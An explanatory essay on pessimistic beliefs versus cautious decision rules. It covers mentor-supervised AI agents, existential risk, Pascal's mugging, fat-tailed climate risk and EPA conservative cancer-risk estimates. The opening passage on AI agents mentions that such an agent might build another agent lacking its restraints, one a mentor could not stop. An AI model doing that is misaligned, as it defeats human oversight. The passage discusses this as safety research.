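*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a successor to this agent that has pessimistic beliefs instead of a pessimistic choice rule. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number. The agent maximizes expected reward. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying something new and, as far as it knows, a great deal to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or lower, and at random times that become less frequent.

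If L is 99, a 2% credence in permanent disaster is enough for the agent to bring in the mentor, since 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 99 is −1. If L is 999,999, a credence of two in a million is enough. The agent's designers know that its rewards can't fall below zero, so they consider the prior they gave it too pessimistic. But Ebtekar and Cohen point out that the designers could get the same effect by letting the agent expect rewards from 0 to 1 and rescaling the real rewards to fit at the top of that range, between 0.99 and 1 when L is 99. Here too, the same cautious policy can be described in terms of either beliefs or utilities.

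The agent's pessimism doesn't build up over time, because the agent updates by Bayes' rule, and experience makes it more confident that familiar situations are safe. The average number of times it calls on the mentor for safety has a fixed limit, however long it runs. It stays wary of new situations, where it can't tell from experience whether disaster will follow.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent will never cause an event of a given complexity before a mentor does. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that can recognise the event, and each extra bit of length doubles the L required. Unlike the 2020 result, this bound doesn't depend on how complex the environment is. They also bound how often the agent does noticeably worse than the best of several mentors. Over T steps, the number of times this happens grows only slightly faster than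 T^(2/3).

The agent can't distinguish good surprises from bad ones, so it may never succeed at a task that requires something no mentor can do. It might also build another agent that lacks its restraints and that a mentor might be unable to stop. The agent is still impossible to compute exactly, so nobody yet knows how well a practical version would balance safety against performance.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers agents that are penalised for departing from a model of a trusted person's behaviour. With an ordinary Bayesian model, the agent avoids actions it knows the person would never take. With a pessimistic model, it also avoids actions the person might never take. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines models that stop making predictions partway through. One can treat the missing probability as the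 chance that the agent dies or as complete ignorance about what comes next. The second interpretation leads back to decision rules for sets of probabilities.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general a learner must either keep asking a mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The learner can ask less and less often when the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that would be learnable if there were no catastrophic risk. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replaces the mentor with the option to abstain. The learner experiments only when it can guarantee that a mistake wouldn't be catastrophic, roughly when the situation is familiar enough. This works only if abstaining is safe, which it isn't for a doctor whose patient will die without treatment.

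## What changes when the possible loss is existential

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A pessimistic bias that grows with the possible loss has no natural limit, and it does the most damage when the loss is largest. This counts against pessimistic beliefs about existential risks, even if stakes this high may seem to justify them when smaller ones don't. They may seem justified because nothing could be worse than ignoring a real threat of extinction.

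### A bias without a limit

Quadrupling the odds of danger raised the laboratory's 0.4% to 1.6%, but multiplying them by 1,000 would raise it to 80%. A safety office might quadruple the odds of any accident that could kill ten people, and raise the multiplier in proportion to the number of possible deaths. For an accident that could kill all eight billion people alive, it would multiply the odds by 3.2 billion. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would become 76%, and a one-in-a-million chance would become 99.97%.

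The office could then hardly tell serious threats from remote ones. In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik makes a similar complaint about assuming the worst. If early studies suggest that one pesticide probably causes cancer and another probably doesn't, a regulator who assumes the worst about both will spend as much on controlling the second as the first. The office's credences could also contradict each other. Humanity can die out only once, so the chance that a pandemic will cause its extinction and the chance that an asteroid will can't add up to more than 100%, but the office might put each above 99%.

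Capping the multiplier at 10 would prevent these absurdities, but as with smaller stakes, the bias would change decisions only when the precaution isn't worth taking.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) states the ordinary rule that the bigger the potential damage, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. The rule lowers how probable a risk must be before we take it seriously, without changing our estimate of how probable it is. Price thinks the journal *Nature* ignored this rule when an editorial dismissed warnings about existential risk from AI. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk.

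### Pascal's mugging

When the stakes are vast enough, even accurate beliefs can lead to extreme advice. In a dialogue by Bostrom (2009), *Pascal's mugging*, an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet. The money in it is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims to have magic powers and promises 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that this is true. His expected gain is therefore 100 happy days, compared with the one he would give up, so he hands over the wallet.

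Eliezer Yudkowsky had named the problem two years earlier in *Pascal's Mugging*. He worried that an AI calculating such probabilities carefully would base everything it did on tiny differences between them.

Pessimistic updating would make Pascal easier to rob. If the mugger threatened him instead of promising him something, Pascal would find larger threats more believable. His confidence should instead fall as the claim grows, as it does earlier in the dialogue. There, he gives the mugger a one in 1,000 chance of returning ten times the money, but a much lower chance of returning 2,000 times the money, because he doubts the mugger has that much.

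The economist Robin Hanson proposed a "leverage penalty", which lowers the credence in a claim as the claimed stakes rise. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that it could also penalise claims that are probable enough to deserve attention. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) gives a version based on evidence, in which officials should rely more on what they know about similar policies when the estimate of a policy's benefits is less reliable. On some models, a policy's expected value then falls as the claimed benefits grow. This is a good answer to a mugger, who can keep inventing larger numbers, but a weaker reason to dismiss an asteroid that threatens eight billion people no matter who reports it.

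Extreme advice is surprisingly hard to rule out altogether. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives her ten years with probability 0.999, then to swap that for one that gives her 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and barely lowers her chance of getting it. After 50,000 trades, her chance of getting anything is less than one in 10²¹. She must accept that this last ticket is better than the first, refuse one of the trades however large the reward, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The same paradox arises for losses, with years of suffering in place of years of happiness.

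One proposed limit is to bound value, so that beyond some point a longer life is hardly any better. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that this works for losses, because extra years of misery don't seem to become less bad. Another proposed limit is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but the result can depend on how people divide up a risk. A one in 100,000 chance of extinction might consist of 1,000 ways to die out, each with a chance of one in 100 million. Someone who ignored every chance below one in a million would ignore all of them, even though the total risk is above that threshold.

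Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* lists further alternatives, and Kosonen has proposed one that avoids the problem of dividing up risks. According to a summary of Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, it ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end. Extinction would still count if there were a meaningful chance of something even worse.

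All such limits have drawbacks. Wilkinson (2020) argues in *In defense of fanaticism* that people who reject extreme gambles must let their choices depend on remote events they can't affect, including what happened in ancient Egypt. Barrett (2024) defends the common-sense view that we should refuse such gambles in *In Defence of Moderation*. A summary of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes a middle position and notes that real choices about existential risk usually shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, and rarely resemble a bet on humanity's only hope.

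None of this matters much unless the probability is tiny. Price makes this point about AI, where many claimed probabilities of disaster are far higher than the one in Pascal's mugging. A 1% chance of extinction means an expected 80 million deaths among people now alive, which is ample reason to act under any of these theories.

### Mistakes that nobody can correct

People who were too cautious about a technology can change their minds later, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. This is a strong reason to delay an irreversible step while there is more to find out, even without a pessimistic belief.

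Suppose a technology would bring a benefit of 100 if it is safe and a loss of 10,000 if it isn't, and the honest credence in danger is 1%. Going ahead now is worth 99 − 100, or −1, and giving up the technology is worth 0. Waiting for a decisive test subtracts 10 but lets people keep the benefit if the technology is safe, so it is worth 99 − 10, or 89. Someone who has inflated their credence in danger to 95% would value waiting at 5 − 10, or −5, and would give up the technology without testing it.

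Tomasik thinks going slowly with any radically new technology has higher expected value than rushing, because people can use the technology for billions of years if it works. The argument is weaker if delay is dangerous too, for example because the technology would prevent some other catastrophe.

Irreversibility also makes beliefs harder to correct. An institution that underestimates the risk of ordinary fires will see more fires than it expected, but one that underestimates the risk of extinction gets no such warning. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) suggests checking whether an estimate implies anything about smaller and more common disasters. For instance, a model that gives the chance of a pandemic killing everyone may also predict how often pandemics kill a million people, which historians can check.

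### The record of extinction alarms

Every past alarm about human extinction that anyone can check was false, but if one had been true, nobody would be here to check it. Survivors would therefore find only false alarms, whether those alarms had a 10% chance of being right or no chance at all.

Normally, surviving a danger is evidence that it was small. If humanity had faced ten independent threats, each with a 10% chance of causing extinction, it would have had only a 35% chance of surviving them all. Someone watching from another planet could count our survival as modest evidence that the threats were smaller than that. It is less clear that we can, since we could not have observed any other outcome.

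Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found this problem in a safety argument for particle accelerators. High-energy particles from space have been striking the Earth and the Moon for billions of years without destroying them, so similar collisions in a laboratory seemed safe. But even if such collisions often destroyed planets, anyone asking the question would be living on one that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument using estimates of when planets form, and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. By then, as Ord and colleagues point out, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States had been running for five years on the basis of the flawed argument.

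The record is more informative about why particular alarms were false. In the 1960s and 1970s, many serious people feared that overpopulation and environmental depletion would soon threaten humanity's survival. If a forecaster also predicted famines along the way, the absence of those famines is ordinary evidence against the forecast, because plenty of people would have survived to record them. A history of such failures is a good reason to trust a forecaster or a method less. It is little evidence about the danger of a new virus that works by a different mechanism, although repeated false alarms may make people less willing to heed a warning about it.

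### Why speculative risks attract more worry

Even people with well-calibrated beliefs should expect most of their extinction fears to prove unfounded. In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, Ben Garfinkel considers someone who hears about a plausible new threat and thinks it has a 10% chance of being a major risk. A thorough investigation would then have about a 90% chance of reassuring them. If some threats are easier to investigate than others, the remaining fears will mostly be about threats that nobody knows how to investigate.

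Garfinkel compares this to two slot machines, each with a 10% chance of always paying and a 90% chance of never paying. You can look up the model number of one machine, but the other has no markings. You will probably learn that the first never pays, and should then prefer the second, even though you have learned nothing about it.

This differs from reading too much into warnings, because the average credence doesn't change. If an investigation would reveal the truth, there is a 90% chance that the 10% credence will fall to zero and a 10% chance that it will rise to 100%, so the average is still 10%.

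Garfinkel's main example is that people who study existential risk worry more about AI than about climate change. Climate scientists work with tested models and precise concepts, while he thinks the arguments about AI rely on rough analogies and ambiguous terms. He considers the greater worry about AI rational, though he thinks it may look excessive in hindsight.

The weak point is the initial credence of 10%. One reader replied that they would later lower their credence to 1% or less for about 99% of the ideas that first strike them as possible threats to human survival. Even if the other 1% proved certain to cause extinction, the initial credence should be at most about 2%. Garfinkel answered that he meant only the few most plausible threats, and that starting below 1% is reasonable for something like the collapse of honeybee populations. His explanation therefore justifies extra worry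 only about threats that there was already good reason to take seriously.

### When the calculation may be wrong

Published estimates of existential risk are sometimes too low. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, assuming its argument is sound. As with the cancer estimate discussed earlier, readers also have to count the risk if the argument is flawed. If there is a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe in that case, this adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. With an estimate that small, practically all of the remaining risk would come from the chance of a mistake.

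Serious mistakes are much more common than one in a billion. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They divide the possible errors into three kinds:

- **Calculation:** NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.
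- **Model:** the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7 and got 15.
- **Theory:** Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew about the heat from radioactive decay.

The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain an error. One analysis of the American collider put the chance that it would produce a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year, but its argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

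Inflating an estimate to be safe is a poor substitute for this correction. An engineer who multiplies one in a billion by ten gets one in 100 million, which is still a hundred times too low in the first example. If the argument were almost certainly sound, the same multiplication would make the estimate too high.

The correction for possible error in a model doesn't depend on the stakes. A one-in-a-billion estimate for a house fire would need the same adjustment, though hardly anyone would bother to make it for one house. The correction can also lower the estimated risk. Suppose a model gives a 99.9% chance of catastrophe, but there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong, in which case the risk is only 1%. The overall probability falls to about 90%.

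Ord and colleagues applied this reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, which some critics feared might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the chance of a flaw in the safety argument was one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought this too bold to assume without further argument.

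This seems the least secure part of their case. Finding a flaw in an argument for safety only takes us back to the probability of disaster we should have assigned without that argument. If that was one in a million, a one in 10,000 chance of a flaw adds only one in ten billion to the risk, well within the limit. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the starting probability, and Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what it is.

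A safety case is more reliable when it rests on several independent arguments, because it fails only if all of them fail. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider used three: that black holes would evaporate, that any which didn't would be unable to lose their electric charge, and that if both claims were wrong, black holes from natural collisions would already have destroyed dense stars. Ord and colleagues also recommend having one team estimate the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real.

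They deny that their method would forbid everything. Dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it might do so too. They also apply the method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should accept the one-in-a-billion estimate as it stands, the 10% chance that they are right raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

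### Fat tails

Limited data can also be a reason to raise the estimated chance of catastrophe. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that we can't learn the chances of extreme events from ordinary experience. If outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an outcome five units below average has a chance of about one in 3.5 million. If that standard deviation is only an estimate from ten observations, the true value could be larger, and the chance rises to about one in 3,700. Statisticians call the resulting distribution fat-tailed, because probability shrinks slowly as outcomes become more extreme.

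Weitzman combines fat tails with a common assumption about how much people value consumption. Let c be future consumption as a share of today's, y its logarithm and η a measure of aversion to risk. An extra unit of consumption is worth c to the power −η, so if η is 2, it is worth 10,000 times as much to a society that has lost 99% of its consumption. The average value of a guaranteed extra unit in the future is

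integral over y of f(y) × e^(−ηy)

where f(y) is the probability density of y. For a bell curve with a known spread, f(y) shrinks faster than the other term grows, and the result is finite. When people have to estimate the spread, f(y) shrinks too slowly and the result is infinite. Weitzman calls this the dismal theorem. It implies that society should give up almost anything for a little more guaranteed consumption in the future.

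Weitzman removes the infinity by assuming a minimum level of consumption below which civilisation ends. The answer is then finite, but it depends heavily on how much people value avoiding that fate, which nobody knows. If they value it at 100 times their annual consumption, the minimum is about 1% of today's level, and if they value it at 1,000 times, it is about 0.1%.

The fatter tail makes extremely good surprises more likely too, so it isn't a pessimistic belief. It should also shrink as evidence improves. Weitzman inferred from 22 studies a 5% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 7°C. After adding gases released by thawing soils and similar effects, he estimated a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, figures he called wildly uncertain. For doubling alone, Phillips-Robins reads the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate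 Change's later findings as a 5% chance of more than 5°C. Even with that lower estimate, a fat tail could put the chance of exceeding 10°C above 1%, whereas a bell curve leaves little chance of more than about 6°C.

*On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) assesses critics' objections to each part of the theorem. Some critics point out that if the first unit sent to the future has infinite value, it follows only that we should send something, not everything. Millner replies that this objection assumes we can send it with certainty. If every climate policy leaves some chance of catastrophe, the infinite value can return. With one standard estimate of climate damage and a fat-tailed distribution of warming, it returns whenever η is above 1.5, and Weitzman considers 2 plausible.

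In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) questions whether the tails are fat enough. He argues that evidence from ancient climates puts an upper limit on warming, and that past collapses in consumption don't fit the theorem. He adds that tails matter to policy only if policy can change them. If nobody could deflect the worst asteroids, their probability should not affect how much we spend on asteroid defence.

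His most persuasive objection is that the theorem's way of valuing catastrophe implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 10 to the power of −1,000,000. Millner agrees that this is a serious fault. If extra consumption has only a finite value to people who have almost nothing, the infinity disappears, and economists have to decide how bad a catastrophe would be, which is a question about values that changing the probabilities can't answer.

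### Catastrophic risks in US agencies

American regulators face these problems when they compare the costs and benefits of a rule. Phillips-Robins cites the judge Richard Posner's estimate that extinction would cost at least $600 trillion. At that minimum, removing a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is worth $600,000, and removing a one-in-a-million chance is worth $600 million. An agency that accepts a one-in-a-billion estimate without considering that it might be too low could therefore undervalue a rule a thousandfold.

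Agencies have more often ignored such risks. Phillips-Robins found no case of a US agency trying to value the prevention of pandemics or bioterrorism in a public cost-benefit assessment of a regulation. He proposed changing Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on analysing regulations, to have agencies quantify catastrophic risks and also explain in words why a policy makes sense. He rejected maximin because no policy can entirely prevent a pandemic, so the worst case is the same whatever officials do. Like Sunstein, he thought that officials need probabilities to screen out implausible threats, and might as well use them to compare costs and benefits.

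In 2023, the US Office of Management and Budget replaced its 2003 guidance with a new *Circular No. A-4*. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new version recommended counting effects on the whole world. This matters greatly for extinction because about 96% of people live outside the United States. The circular also set a default discount rate of 2% a year, up from 1.7% in the draft. A $600 trillion loss 200 years from now counts as about $21 trillion today at 1.7%, but about $11 trillion at 2%.

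Robinson reports in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that the government has withdrawn that version, though a similar circular on federal investments, A-94, was still in place when she wrote. Cordes (2026), who reviewed the draft for the budget office, thinks research had advanced enough since 2003 to justify a substantial update. Graham and Noe (2026) discuss which of the Biden administration's changes to regulatory review might last, including those on when an agency must compare costs and benefits.

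Phillips-Robins's request for an explanation in words would be useful under any version of the guidance. If an agency has to describe how an experiment could cause a catastrophe, it can dismiss a mugger's story without ignoring every small probability. But officials would have to accept an unfamiliar mechanism if the evidence supported it, or the requirement would lead them to overlook the new dangers it should help them notice.

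## Institutions that build pessimism into their estimates

US agencies have rarely quantified the risk of a pandemic, but for decades they have made deliberately high estimates of the risk of cancer from chemicals. In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Nichols and Zeckhauser concluded that this practice might leave the public less safe. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had just told its assessors to look for a "plausible upper bound", a figure that the true risk almost certainly doesn't exceed. The officials who decided what to regulate usually saw only that number, without the range of plausible estimates or the most likely one.

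### How the estimates climbed

An assessor had to estimate how much of a chemical escapes, how much of it people take in, and how much cancer results. The assessor could choose a high value at each step.

When the EPA estimated emissions, it often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. It assumed that manufacturers would sell a new dye for 40 years, though the average dye stayed on the market less than a third as long. Its early estimate of benzene emissions from one type of chemical plant was about five times its final estimate.

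To estimate exposure, the agency used weather data from Pittsburgh, where pollution often stays near the ground, for all plants of the same type, wherever they were. According to an industry critique that used local weather data, the resulting estimates were more than 50% too high on average. To estimate the highest individual risk, assessors imagined someone who spends their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot.

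The link between dose and cancer was the most uncertain part. Only large doses cause enough tumours to count, so assessors had to extrapolate to doses that could be thousands of times smaller. The EPA assumed a straight line, on which a thousandth of the dose carries a thousandth of the risk. On most other models the risk falls faster than the dose, and the straight line often gives a risk hundreds or thousands of times higher than theirs. No feasible experiment could show which model was right. Several smaller choices also raised the result:

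| Choice | What the EPA used | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the line to the data | Top of the 95% confidence range | Usually 2 to 3 times higher |
| Converting animal doses to human ones | Surface area instead of weight | About 13 times higher from mice, 6 times from rats |
| Counting tumours | Benign ones as well as malignant | Higher, by an amount that varies |
| Choosing among animal tests | The most sensitive strain or sex | Higher, especially after many tests |

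The effects of cautious choices like these multiply. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and the assessor sets each at twice its expected value, the estimate will be 2⁵, or 32, times the risk's expected value. Analysts estimating the risk from perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, tried only two options for each of three factors. The highest estimate, which the EPA's usual method would have produced, was 35,000 times the lowest.

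### Padding that varies between risks

Assessors who exaggerate some risks more than others can rank them in the wrong order. If one pesticide is twice as dangerous as another, but assessors double their estimate for the first and multiply their estimate for the second by ten, the second will look two and a half times as dangerous as the first. Banning the second would then drive farmers to the more dangerous product.

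Padded risk estimates can also mislead someone who cares only about avoiding cancer. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's main example, chemical A carries a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 for each year of exposure. Chemical B has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. An official who compares upper bounds will choose A. But the overall risk from B is 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is half the risk from A.

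Nichols and Zeckhauser add that risk aversion makes no difference here, because a person either gets cancer or doesn't, and B makes cancer less likely. This is right as long as everyone accepts the 5% chance that B is dangerous. If experts put that chance anywhere between 2% and 15%, the risk from B could be as high as 1.5 in 10,000, and someone following the Gilboa–Schmeidler rule would choose A. Even then, choosing A would not require reporting the risk from B as 1 in 1,000.

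The choice is harder for a whole population, because B would harm either many people or none. Nichols and Zeckhauser put the population at a million. A would then cause about 100 cancers a year, while B would have a 5% chance of causing 1,000. Some people would choose A because its worst case is milder. Nichols and Zeckhauser doubt that 1,000 deaths in one accident are worse than 1,000 separate deaths. If they are, officials should count them as a greater loss without changing the probability. Officials should do the same if cancer is an especially bad way to die.

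A decision about petrol shows how padding some risk estimates more than others could have done harm. In 1985 the EPA tightened its limit on lead in petrol. It expected this to reduce the number of children with potentially hazardous lead levels by 150,000, and perhaps to prevent 5,000 deaths a year from heart and artery disease. Critics objected that petrol with less lead would probably contain more benzene, which causes cancer.

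The two risk estimates were hardly comparable. For benzene, assessors started with workers who had breathed several hundred parts per million, extrapolated in a straight line down to several parts per billion, and applied the result to the entire US population. For deaths from lead, they counted only white men aged 40 to 59, because the best data covered that group. If they had treated lead the way they treated benzene, the lead estimate would have been many times higher.

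The EPA went ahead with the rule partly because even the inflated estimate of cancers caused by benzene from service stations was fewer than four a year. Further analysis also suggested that the rule would reduce benzene overall, because leaded petrol was ruining the catalytic converters that remove benzene from exhaust. If the estimate had been slightly larger and the EPA had done no further analysis, the deliberate overestimate might have kept lead in petrol for longer.

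Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend that officials use the expected risk. If there is a 90% chance that a chemical's risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000, the expected risk is 1.9 in 100,000. That is about a fifth of the conservative estimate, but almost twice the most likely estimate.

Money spent on an exaggerated risk isn't available for other dangers. Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2019), in *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks*, report that cleaning up 99 American hazardous waste sites had a median cost of $10.9 billion for each cancer case prevented, or roughly 1,000 times what preventing a case is worth. That calculation uses the EPA's upper-bound risk estimates. If those were 32 times too high, the real cost would be about $350 billion per case. Public pressure may explain some of this spending. In one of their surveys, people who thought a weedkiller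 in drinking water posed a risk to them would pay an average of $229 a year for a filter, those who were unsure would pay $168, and those who thought it didn't would pay $83.

### Finkel's defence of conservative estimates

Adam Finkel, a risk analyst at the research institute Resources for the Future, defended conservative estimates in 1989. He accepted that they can distort priorities, but thought that critics failed to distinguish careless assumptions from prudent ones. Anyone can check whether a person really lives at a factory's fence, but it is much harder to find out how a small dose affects people, and he thought some caution was reasonable in that case.

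One of Finkel's examples is a test in which 5 of 50 rats develop tumours. The obvious estimate of the risk is 10%, but the true risk could be higher. Finkel overstates this uncertainty when he says that the test is only weak evidence against a risk several times as high. If the risk were 20%, five or fewer rats would develop tumours in only about 5% of such tests, and if it were 30%, in fewer than one in a thousand. The uncertainty in this step justifies at most doubling the estimate.

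Finkel also pointed out that assessors often ignored the vapours people breathe when they shower in contaminated water, and assumed that people vary as little in their sensitivity as inbred laboratory rats. Pessimistic assumptions elsewhere might make up for these omissions, but only by luck, since nobody had worked out how large the omissions were.

His best evidence comes from about two dozen substances, including cigarette smoke and vinyl chloride, that had reasonably reliable data on both people and animals. On average, conservative extrapolation from animals agreed fairly well with the cancers that researchers had found in people. This is a good reason to doubt that the method always overestimates risk, but it is weaker evidence about chemicals that have never visibly harmed anyone, because substances that cause a lot of cancer are more likely to have good human data.

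Finkel also argues that when uncertainty is skewed towards high values, a typical value underestimates the average harm. In a sample of 5,000 homes in Pennsylvania, a few very high readings of radon, a radioactive gas, pulled the average up to about 10 picocuries per litre, a level that only about 20% of the homes exceeded.

Suppose a risk is the product of five independent factors, each with a middle value of 1 and a 5% chance of being above 5, and each lopsided in the way Finkel describes. (The figures assume that the logarithm of each factor follows a bell curve.)

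| Way of summarising the risk | Result |
|---|---|
| Middle estimate | 1 |
| Average | 11 |
| Level with a 5% chance of being exceeded | 37 |
| Five upper bounds multiplied together | 3,125 |

Finkel is right that a middle estimate can be dangerously low, since the average here is 11 times higher. But this supports using the average, as Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend. Multiplying the upper bounds gives a result almost 300 times the average, and the true risk has only about a 1 in 8,500 chance of being that high.

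Finkel proposed reporting every plausible value along with its probability, so that officials could choose openly how cautious to be. The EPA had recently lowered its risk estimate for the solvent methylene chloride by a factor of nine. Federal researchers found that if the agency had wanted a figure with only a 5% chance of being too low, it might have had to raise the estimate by half. Without the full distribution, officials couldn't have known how much less cautious the new estimate was.

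### When the best figure is a biased one

Finkel argued that a "best estimate" is not neutral, because choosing any single number implies a view about which errors matter. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) supports him by showing that when underestimates are worse than overestimates, the best single forecast is above the expected value, even if the forecaster's beliefs are accurate.

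One of their examples is called linex loss. If e is the actual value minus the forecast, then

loss = exp(a × e) − a × e − 1

When a is positive, the loss grows exponentially for underestimates and roughly in a straight line for overestimates. With a = 1, a forecast that is 4 too low loses about 50, and one that is 4 too high loses about 3. To find the forecast with the lowest average loss, set the derivative of that average to zero. The result is the logarithm of the average of exp(a × actual value), divided by a. If the forecaster's uncertainty follows a bell curve, this simplifies to

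best forecast = mean + (a ÷ 2) × variance

Suppose engineers expect a river to peak at 10 feet, with a variance of 4, and a is 1. Their best forecast is 10 + ½ × 4, or 12 feet. Its average loss is 2, compared with about 6.4 for a forecast of 10 feet. A simpler rule applies when each foot of underestimation is, say, four times as bad as each foot of overestimation. The best forecast is then the level the river has an 80% chance of staying below, about 11.7 feet.

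This is the best formal defence of a conservative figure, and it doesn't require pessimistic updating. The engineers still believe that the river will peak at 10 feet on average, and would use 10 in a bet that penalised overestimates and underestimates equally. They chose 12 feet as the height of the wall. The same formula gives the robust value in Hansen and Sargent's approach when a equals 1 ÷ θ, a connection that Christoffersen and Diebold note.

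The right margin depends on how uncertain the forecast is. If better instruments cut the variance from 4 to 1, the best forecast falls to 10.5. Engineers who keep adding 2 feet will then have an average loss of about 1.2, compared with 0.65 if they added no margin. A fixed safety factor can therefore become harmful as knowledge improves.

The margin also depends on who is using the forecast. A farm manager who is afraid of running short of water may have an a of −1, which makes the best forecast 8 feet. The engineers and the manager hold the same beliefs about the river, but neither could safely use the other's forecast. And if the engineers pass on 12 feet as their expected peak, a mayor who applies the same formula will plan for 14 feet. The defence therefore works for a figure that one user prepares for one purpose, or that comes with the mean and variance. It doesn't justify the EPA's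 old practice of giving only an upper bound to officials, who then weighed it against costs.

### What US agencies do now

The EPA partly met its critics' demands in 2005. Its *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005) called for central estimates alongside upper and lower bounds where practicable. The *Notice of Availability of the Document Entitled Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005) explained that assessors should start with the data and use default assumptions only to fill gaps. The default for converting doses swallowed by animals into human doses was also less cautious than scaling by surface area, raising the estimate from mouse data about 7 times instead of 13. But the EPA still assumed a straight line between dose and risk when nobody knew enough about how a chemical causes cancer. Its *Summary Response to Public Comments* defended defaults that protect health,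 while noting continued concern about how much caution they add up to.

The Trump administration has gone much further. *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, a White House executive order from May 2025, lets agencies rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions" only if the law requires it or the assumptions are otherwise pertinent. As one example, the order cites a federal fisheries agency that used a worst-case projection for the North Atlantic right whale even though it thought the projection was very likely wrong. An appeals court overturned the agency's opinion.

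Fotouhi (2026), the EPA's deputy administrator, repeats the objection about compounding in an April memo, *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments*. He argues that "stacked" conservative assumptions can put a "safe" exposure far below levels that occur naturally. He directs the EPA's regulatory offices to take over work from the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), a central programme that had assessed the toxicity of chemicals since 1985, and to review past decisions that relied on it. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Directed a Shift Away from Using IRIS Values* (2026), IRIS assessments had gone through outside peer review and public comment.

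Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted to keep scientific assessment separate from policy, partly so that officials couldn't alter a risk estimate to fit a decision they had already made. Moving assessments into the offices that write regulations makes it easier for officials to alter the estimates, whether they want them higher or lower.

Fotouhi's main example is ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals need for sterilising equipment. Critics say that the IRIS value for it is at least 10,000 times lower than the amount naturally present in the human body. But if the value marks a one-in-a-million risk and risk rises in a straight line with dose, a 10,000-fold gap means that the natural amount carries a 1% risk, which may be too high but isn't absurd. The EPA's analysis, which looked at two sources of uncertainty, found that the value might be up to five times too strict.

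*Calif. steps up chemical reviews amid EPA program demise* (Borst, 2026) reports that California's draft value is very similar to the one the EPA adopted in 2016. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *EPA Leadership Strip the Agency of Its Ability to Protect Us* argues that one of two new studies the EPA cites actually supports the 2016 value.

The EPA has also proposed to stop assuming that formaldehyde's cancer risk is proportional to the dose, however small. ProPublica reported in December 2025 that the agency would instead assume a threshold below which formaldehyde causes no cancer, nearly doubling the amount it considers safe to inhale. Two senior officials involved had worked for the chemical industry's main trade group. The EPA said that it was correcting flawed analyses and that its ethics office had approved the officials' work on the issue.

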